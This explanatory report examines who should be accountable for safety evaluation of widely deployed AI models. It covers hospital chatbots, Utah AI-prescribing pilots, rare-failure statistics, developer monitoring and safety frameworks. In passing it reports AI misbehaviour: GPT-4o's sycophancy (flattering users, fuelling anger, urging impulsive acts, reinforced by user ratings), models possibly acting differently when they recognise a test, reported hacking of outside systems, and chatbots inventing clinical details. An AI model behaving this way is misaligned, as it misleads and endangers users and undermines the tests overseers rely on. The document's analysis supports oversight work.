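# Who should be accountable for the safety evaluation of widely deployed AI models

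## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI model's safety evaluation?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and other data, and that people use for tasks the company never chose, from writing software to asking about a rash. The developer (called a "provider" in European Union law) is the company that trains the model and first releases it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model, or a product built on it, in its own work or services, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

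A developer can release a model by putting it into its own app, selling access through an API (an interface that lets other firms' software send the model requests), or publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes it an open-weight model. Many models reach people by more than one route. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People use it through Anthropic's website, through the API, or inside other firms' products such as the code editor Cursor. Billions of people now use general-purpose AI in some form. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care every day, as Palmer (2026) reported in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*.

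### Safety evaluation and who carries it out

A safety evaluation is any structured attempt to find out whether a model can or does cause harm, before or after release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave; benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule; and assessments of risk in a single field, such as medicine. Reading a sample of real conversations after release also counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses something, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can involve both.

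Evaluators differ in how independent they are of the developer. First-party evaluation is done in-house by the developer, second-party evaluation by a contractor the developer hires, and third-party evaluation by someone independent of the developer. In-house testers know the most about the model, but their employer also wants to sell it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. A contractor brings an outside perspective but still depends on the developer for fees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for third-party evaluation because thousands of people are willing to do it, their backgrounds are varied, and they are free of commercial ties. However, third parties need access and permission, and the developer usually controls both.

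Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice and are counted in both groups. The provisions cover deployers as well as developers, and deployers do not fit neatly into these categories. A hospital that tests a chatbot before buying it is independent of the company that trained the model, but it has its own reasons for wanting the chatbot to pass.

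### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Someone who tests a model is accountable only if they also owe others an explanation of what they found. The most widely used definition of accountability in writing about algorithms comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union. Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

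A forum can be a single person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information, without any commitment.

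This requires more than transparency. A developer that publishes a long safety report with each new model gives a forum information to judge, and Bovens treats such openness as a prerequisite for accountability. But if no one in particular can demand answers about the report or penalize bad ones, the developer is still not accountable. Answering to many forums can also cause difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He lists at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each with its own standards of conduct, so a hospital might explain one failure to a court, an inspector, a medical board and a patients' group and receive four different verdicts.

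Responsibility for a task is the duty to get it done, while liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse the two, and that fixating on who pays obscures other questions, including who must answer. In practice, either can exist without accountability. An engineer can be responsible for a test without ever having to answer to a forum, and a company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the accountable party need not be the one who caused the harm. A society may instead pick the company most able to pay, the one best placed to explain, or the officer at the top.

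### The problem of many hands

Somebody has to be the accountable party, and with software it is often hard to say who. This is known as the "problem of many hands", a phrase Bovens traces to a 1980 article by D. F. Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote in 2022, revisits it for machine learning. In her original account, many people build a program inside a company where nobody makes every decision. Separate teams write separate parts, the program relies on other people's programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. When something goes wrong, the person whose decision led to the failure may not have worked on the part that visibly failed.

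Machine learning adds to the number of people who may share responsibility for a harm. One group chooses the data, another the type of model, another the measure of success, and another monitors the results in use. Many products also start from a model that another company has already trained, which itself involved many people. Its makers designed it for general use, and the buyer applies it to something specific. Cooper and colleagues ask whether, if harm follows, the makers failed to state the limits of proper use or the buyer failed to check them. They consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem and say its difficulty does not excuse giving up.

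Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability when many people in an organisation were involved: treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top accountable for everyone, hold any member accountable for the whole, or judge each person by what they did. The first is the most practical for outsiders because they don't have to work out which official did what. It suits a ministry or a company, but a chatbot's supply chain contains several organisations joined by contracts, with nobody in charge of them all.

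Another of Nissenbaum's barriers is the "bug", an error that everyone accepts as inevitable. Statistical models make this excuse more plausible because their makers expect them to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Each cancer it misses can be dismissed as one of the expected 6% of errors, and then nobody answers for it. Nissenbaum also lists blaming the computer as a barrier. A computer can cause harm but cannot bear moral blame, so blaming it lets the people involved avoid responsibility.

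### Five tasks

Safety evaluation involves several responsibilities. Someone must run the tests, watch the model in use, judge the results, order a fix when the results are bad, and answer for harm when the fix comes too late. Different parties often hold these responsibilities.

Several organisations can share even the work of running the tests. In a 2025 joint exercise among national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. They conclude that taking part in an evaluation gives an institute no authority over it. They count an evaluator as independent only if it can use its own judgement and publish freely, run and repeat the tests, and sustain its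 work over time.

Where a model runs determines who can monitor it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, inside its own secure network. Over five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it. In an arrangement like this, the developer has no evidence from the model's use unless the hospital shares it. The hospital's evidence was also incomplete, because staff sent in less feedback once the tool became routine. Yuksel recommends automated monitoring to compensate.

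Judging means deciding whether a given failure rate is acceptable, which depends on values as much as measurement. A developer's board, a hospital committee or a regulator might do it. Ordering a fix differs from making one, since a regulator that can demand a change still needs someone able to carry it out. In Bovens's terms, those who judge and order are the forum and whoever answers for harm is the actor, so a company that does all five is both forum and actor.

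### A hospital's chatbot

Hartford HealthCare, a Connecticut hospital group, launched a chatbot called PatientGPT in April 2026. K Health, a clinical AI company in which Hartford owns a stake, built it. The chatbot uses patients' medical records to explain lab results, answer health questions and flag possible drug interactions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Hartford told Fierce Healthcare that the chatbot does not diagnose, prescribe or operate autonomously (*Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*). Palmer does not name the underlying model, so this example assumes that K Health built on a general-purpose model from a large developer, as many such firms do.

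*Running the tests.* The developer would have tested its model in general, before it was considered for patients in Connecticut. In later tests of the chatbot itself, red-teaming found a failure rate of 8.5% in high-risk scenarios. The failures included rating urgent symptoms as less urgent and making up clinical details. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher in Boston, told Palmer that such a rate is not abnormal for serious red-teaming, but that it is hard to interpret because the study did not specify the scenarios. A pilot of 400 real conversations in March then found no apparent safety problems, but 400 is a small sample for this purpose. Even if the conversations were representative and reviewers caught every error, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one conversation in 130. HealthTech (2026) reports that Hartford expects to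 have invited more than a million adults by the end of 2026.

During the pilot, a clinician or other care provider monitored every conversation. After launch, providers were to review about 20 random conversations a day, while a separate AI agent was to review all of them. If that agent misses something, the "blaming the computer" barrier applies to the monitoring too, and the people who chose to rely on the agent have to answer for what it missed. Laurah Turner, an AI researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked Palmer what happens to a patient if the chatbot wrongly reassures them and the agent never flags it, and whether patients can report such errors.

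*Judging.* K Health's founder, Ran Shaul, said of the pilot, "We think we passed the test." Hartford's AI governance board receives a report for every 500 to 1,000 conversations. The board is a kind of forum, but it belongs to a hospital group that owns part of the builder.

*Ordering a fix.* Hartford can switch the chatbot off or restrict who uses it. K Health can rewrite the chatbot's instructions and the clinical flowcharts that guide its questions. Only the developer can retrain its own closed model, and it can also set conditions on how others use it. Anthropic, for example, said in a statement for a Washington Post article, also published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision in patient care. Read literally, such a condition would be hard to reconcile with a chatbot that answers patients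 directly while clinicians read 20 conversations a day.

*Answering for harm.* Palmer writes that hospitals are more directly liable for their chatbots than the makers of consumer chatbots are. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, doubts that a hospital with its brand on the product can rely on the same "regulatory haze" for protection.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | Harm to it if the chatbot fails |
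|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model; its own test results; complaints from other products | The model; the terms of use | Lost business, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Software firm | The instructions and flowcharts around the model; red-team results | Those instructions and flowcharts; the choice of model | Loss of the contract and of future ones |
| Hospital | Medical records; reviewers' findings; what happened to the patient afterwards | Whether the chatbot runs, for whom, and how closely staff watch it | Legal claims and lost trust |
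| Patient | Symptoms, and what the chatbot wrote | Whether to follow the advice or complain | Injury or death |

One failure shows how these columns are related. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested health agents that deal directly with patients and found that their most common safety failure was recognising suicidal thoughts without giving the number of a crisis line. This was also nearly the only safety failure left in the strongest agents. Palmer reports no such case at Hartford, but if one occurred, the developer might already know of the problem from other customers and could train the model to correct it for all of them. K Health could add a rule that displays the number. The patient's family would call the hospital first, but the hospital could make neither change by itself, and it would learn of the omission only if a reviewer or the AI agent caught it, or if the patient came to harm.

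Views differ on whether developers should remain accountable once others deploy their models. One view is that responsibility shifts to deployers as use spreads. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged US officials to concentrate on operators, meaning those who put an algorithm to work, because their decisions matter most to its effects on society. The other view is that deployers take on duties of their own while the developer keeps its existing ones. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published after gathering comments on the question, takes this second view. It argues that both should be accountable because developers have privileged knowledge and make the early decisions, while deployers control the setting and may alter the model. It adds that developers should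 tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers should tell developers about actual effects. Brundage and colleagues add that repairing the model improves every product built on it, which a single deployer, such as a hospital, cannot do.

The Hartford example supports the second view, at least for a model that its developer still hosts. By using the model, the hospital learns things the developer does not know, but the developer can still change the model. The case of open-weight models is less clear, because a developer that has published the parameters cannot monitor or recall the copies.

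## What does wide use reveal that testing before release cannot?

Developers test a model on far fewer conversations than its users will later have with it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes typical evaluation sets as having hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions of queries a day. Even if the test queries were a perfect sample of what people will ask, a failure could be too rare to appear among them and still happen every day after release.

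### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a model fails in some particular way with probability p in each conversation, and that conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. One test goes well with probability 1 − p. All of n tests go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the testers see at least one failure with probability

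1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure happens once in a million conversations, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Testers would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. After release, a billion conversations would produce about 1,000 cases.

Testers usually face the reverse problem. They have run n tests, seen no failures, and want to know how large p could still be. Setting the probability of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. This rule gives the figure of one in 130 for Hartford's 400 clean conversations.

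Under this rule, n conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3/n, so the next n conversations could still contain about three failures on average.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah illustrates these limits in medicine. Since autumn 2026, adults there have been able to get a first prescription for a topical acne treatment from an app, Nolla Derm, without visiting a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI system chooses from preapproved treatments based on facial images and structured clinical data. The pilot excludes severe acne and, for now, oral drugs.

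Physicians check less as Nolla Health's pilot of AI prescribing goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last.

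If reviewers find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the error rate. If they find none among 500, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170.

Both limits depend on cases being independent and reviewers catching every error. Cases would not be independent if, for example, the app did badly on a skin tone that few of the early patients had. The 500 would then provide very little evidence about the patients most at risk. If reviewers caught only half the errors, both limits would double, to 6% and 1.2%.

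An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, gives some reason to doubt that a single reviewer is enough. Physicians agreed with the system's decisions in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. So the second review changed the verdict on the AI in about 6% of cases.

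The last stage of the acne pilot is much weaker at finding errors that patients don't notice themselves. With a 10% sample, an error would have to happen about 22 times before reviewers had a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

To move from one stage to the next, Nolla needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement with physicians. The agreement target is not demanding, since the company says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A possible error rate of one in 170 may be fine for acne creams but would be alarming for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The company says it started with acne partly because the risk is low.

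### Failures that nobody was measuring

Some failures escape testing for reasons other than rarity. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

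The update had generally done well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions and habits with those of other users. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B tests had liked it.

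More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The behaviour was common enough to become obvious within days, so a fairly small test could probably have found it if it had measured the right thing. Relying on use alone is also risky, because the A/B test involved real use and its results were misleading. OpenAI suspects that users' approval also contributed to the behaviour. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

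Testing before release could have revealed this failure, since OpenAI's own testers had picked up a hint of it. The company calls its decision to launch anyway "the wrong call", and has since promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to add tests for sycophancy. One of the more useful results of wide use is that a failure users run into becomes a test for the next version.

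OpenAI had at least discussed sycophancy beforehand, but other failures depend on circumstances that nobody at the developer has thought of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as an example of unintended uses that emerge after release. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) points out that firms that adapt a general-purpose model to their own product can unintentionally weaken its safety features. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that a model may perform differently once connected to a web browser, and that nobody can foresee everything that will happen when two AI systems interact. A developer could test for any one of these if somebody suggested it, but the possibilities are endless, and users encounter them faster than testers do.

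### Counting the people at risk

A developer can test before release how a model replies to someone who writes about suicide, but only learns after release how many users do. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT alone, alongside its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent, and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the first group was at least 1.2 million people a week and the second at least 560,000.

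The shares of messages are even smaller, at 0.05% for suicidal intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. A reviewer who read a random sample of 400 ChatGPT messages would have only about an 18% chance of seeing one with signs of suicidal intent.

These are rough estimates of how many people were in distress. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI as saying that the messages "indicate possible signs" of an emergency. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress or how often it responded badly.

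Estimating the number of bad responses requires a failure rate for real conversations, which OpenAI's published tests don't provide. Its mental-health tests deliberately use situations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also says that its changes, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Without the starting rate, though, that reduction doesn't show how many remain. If the model still mishandled 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, that would be 12,000 people a week. At 0.1% it would be 1,200. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer because they do not have the conversations.

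### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can learn more from a small test than the number of failures. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, start from the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the thousandth time. They call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A test that runs each query once and records a pass or a fail does not measure this probability.

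Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, and find that the worst query's probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. For example, if the worst query in 100 produces harmful instructions once in 10^6 tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10^4 tries, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under their rule, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or one try in 460, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or one try in 60. So a developer who had tested 1,000 queries without one harmful answer would still have a warning that some queries after release will produce harmful answers quite often.

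Researchers tested the forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. In a broader set of trials on the worst single query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a launch decision, but a developer still learns much more from such a forecast than from seeing a model pass 900 tests.

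The method has fairly serious limits. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and real ones are far larger than that. Test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so only their number differed, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to what works. Somebody also has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. The method could not have predicted GPT-4o's sycophancy unless someone had first decided to score answers for it.

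One remedy for the change in queries is to build tests from real traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small beta test, and OpenAI takes a similar approach with its hard cases, which it calls "Production Benchmarks". Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, and a conversation taken from real use should give them fewer clues than an invented one. However, these tests can miss new kinds of queries, because past traffic contains only what past users asked.

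### Does a long record of use shift the burden of proof?

Once hundreds of millions of people have used a model for a year, its defenders can argue that critics should have to show that it is dangerous. This argument has considerable merit. Such wide use covers a greater variety of people and tasks than any set of tests, and a billion conversations without a particular failure put its rate below about three in a billion. No evidence can prove a rate of zero, so a critic who demands proof of safety without saying how much evidence would be enough sets an impossible standard. Holding back a useful system can also harm people. Nolla, for example, defends its app by arguing that some people would otherwise wait a long time for treatment or never get it.

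The argument works best for failures that appear immediately and that users can recognise. If a model often wrote code that would not run, programmers would notice within a day, so a year without complaints would be evidence that the model rarely did this.

Evidence from wide use is weaker when the model keeps changing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, and the April 2025 update showed how differently a new version can behave under the same name. Evidence from earlier versions still has some value because much of the model stays the same. After an update, a service as large as ChatGPT can build a new record of common failures in days, but a new record of rare or slow-developing failures takes longer.

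Harms that nobody notices never enter the record. If only one case of harm in a thousand is reported, a billion conversations without a report provide only as much evidence of safety as a million that were properly checked and found harmless. Up to about 3,000 cases could have gone unseen. A developer's own monitoring can catch more of them, but public incident databases depend on somebody recognising the harm and reporting it. Slow harms are especially hard to notice. For example, someone who comes to depend on a chatbot over several months might give every conversation a thumbs-up.

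The way people use a model also changes. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A long record of helping with recipes and spreadsheets is weak evidence of how a model treats someone who is grieving. Vadlamani and colleagues note that people may also change their behaviour in response to the system, so even the same group of users may soon act differently.

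A clean record in wide use is weak evidence that a model won't cause a failure that could kill thousands of people. A billion conversations without a disaster are compatible with about three disasters in the next billion, and the most popular models reach a billion conversations quickly. That rate would be tolerable for a minor failure such as a bad recipe. For a catastrophe, the evidence of safety has to come from elsewhere, for example from tests of whether the model is able to help with an attack at all.

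I would add the matter of who holds the evidence.

Critics mostly cannot see users' conversations with a model, and Gailmard and colleagues say regulators know significantly less than developers. Requiring critics to prove harm would put the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it, and would give developers a reason not to look too hard for harm themselves.

Utah has already had a version of this dispute. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026, about three months after Doctronic's renewals began, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the state's job was to evaluate whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules.

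The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about the same stage of the pilot, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that it was too early for firm conclusions. That caution deserves more weight than the lack of reported incidents, because a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. The record therefore reflected the combined work of the AI and the clinicians, and showed little about how the AI would perform alone. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had also found possible weaknesses that a few months of ordinary use had not revealed.

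The state's contract for the acne pilot leaves most of the responsibility with the company, Nolla. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The agreement runs for twelve months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. Nolla can move to less supervision in stages if its record is good, but only for the treatments and patients that produced that record. Anything outside the proposal requires a written amendment signed by the state, even if the acne treatments have gone well.

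## How well do developers check their own deployed models?

Utah left the monitoring of the acne app to the company that runs it. Developers of general-purpose models also mostly monitor their own products, for good practical reasons. A developer that hosts its model can see what people ask and how the model replies, across every product that sends requests to its servers, unless a contract or a privacy setting prevents it. It can also change or withdraw the model, which a regulator or a hospital can only ask it to do.

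Developers can also often prevent harm most cheaply, because one repair to a model, such as adding the missing crisis line number, reaches every product built on it. Scholars of law and economics call such a party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argue that the law should place the burden of prevention on it. The argument works best for faults in the model itself, since a hospital, for example, can ensure more cheaply than a developer that a nurse is on duty to answer urgent messages.

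Leaving the task to developers also lets them experiment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists many weaknesses of voluntary promises, but grants that they let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. Methods of monitoring chatbots are still new, and a detailed rule written today might lock in a poor one.

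All of this supports having developers do the testing and monitoring, but it gives much less support to letting them decide alone whether the results are good enough.

### Commercial pressure

A developer that finds a serious fault in a popular model loses money if it delays or withdraws the model. If it does neither, users and bystanders suffer much of the harm. Very large sums are at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a stock-market value above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

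Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had noticed a danger and the failure was in how executives responded, which more testing would not fix. OpenAI had likewise launched the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts.

Developers sometimes put safety ahead of commercial pressure. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. He also said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could make confident safety decisions. Outsiders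 can't count how often developers do this, because they usually hear about an internal warning only if the company announces that it acted or somebody tells a newspaper that the warning was ignored.

A developer's reputation gives it a reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned." This incentive is weak for slow or unnoticed harms that nobody traces to a chatbot.

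### How a developer monitors a model in use

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, which are programs (often smaller AI models) that score a message or reply for signs of a particular problem, such as a request for help with a weapon. When the score passes a threshold, the system can block the reply, replace it with a safer one or queue the conversation for review.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would read more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a billion conversations a day, it would flag about ten million, far too many for people to read. Adding a second automated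 check or raising the threshold would reduce the number of flags but let more harmful conversations through.

Classifiers also find only the problems they were built to find. To look for others, a developer can summarise large numbers of conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic described an early system for doing this, Clio, in 2024. A language model first notes the topic and other features of each conversation, and software then groups similar conversations. The language model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details, and arranges the groups under broader headings. Analysts browse the groups for anything unexpected. To protect privacy, the system drops groups that contain too few people, so a dangerous failure that has happened to only a handful of people might never appear.

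The developer can then warn a user, limit what they can do, or ban them. Looking at a whole account also helps to detect someone who splits a harmful project into requests that each seem innocent. But a banned user can open another account or switch to an open-weight model on their own computer. When people reach the model through another company's product, the developer may see only that company's account, so a ban would cut off all of its customers because of one.

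Staged release limits the damage from faults that earlier checks miss. The developer starts with a small share of users, as in an A/B test, and expands the release if nothing looks wrong. On a service with a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about ten times a day in a trial on 1% of traffic. Somebody still has to recognise these failures, as the GPT-4o trial showed. If a problem appears later, a developer that hosts the model itself can roll back to the previous version.

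Outsiders see little of how developers check their deployed models. Users notice when a model refuses a request or when they lose an account, but they don't know what threshold was applied or how many other people it affected. Researchers can find gaps in the filters by sending test messages, but they learn little about how the filters handle real traffic. Developers publish some summaries of use and accounts of misuse, and they choose what to include. News outlets usually don't report small changes to a classifier, though they do cover the rollback of a famous model.

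The most useful number for an outsider would be the miss rate, the share of harmful conversations that monitoring fails to catch. Even the developer can only estimate it, by checking a random sample of conversations that no classifier flagged. In the example above, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 of those, on average, to find one harmful conversation. An AI model could read them much faster, but it might overlook the same things as the classifier. A developer could publish the estimate and its uncertainty without exposing anyone's messages.

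### Promises in safety frameworks

Because so little monitoring data is public, outsiders have mostly judged developers by their promises. The main promises about severe risks are in safety frameworks, where a developer explains which of these risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024.

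*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a good framework would contain. A company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and sets a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet if that sign appears. For example, if a model can guide a novice through most steps of making a dangerous virus, the company's filters must block a stated share of such requests. If the company cannot meet the standard, it stops development or deployment until it can. The safeguards include usage monitoring, and the company should keep checking that they work, because attackers may find new methods even if the model stays the same.

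Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. They calculated that a company would score 51% if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

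| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, low governance scores are harder to excuse. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a role resembling that of a dedicated executive risk officer.

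Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. GPT-4o's sycophancy showed that this is a serious omission for widely used models.

The frameworks' vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its commitments. Many companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who can veto a launch. This matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues call it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

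SaferAI graded what companies have written down, so a score of 34% doesn't measure how safe a company is. The company may do more than its documents say, or less. The grades also involve judgement, and they record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. A comparison with other AI companies is fairer but still unflattering, because the median company could nearly triple its score by adopting commitments that its competitors have already made.

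Companies can also weaken their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had less specific or less demanding commitments than earlier versions, with no clear justification for the change. In February 2026, after that grading, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did, so its 34% grade applies to an earlier framework, not the current one. A reasonable argument for such a change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, others may take its customers and its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer. But if every company will stop only when the others do, none may ever stop. Stelling and colleagues had already raised a similar worry that companies measuring their risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

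### What companies did about their 2023 promises

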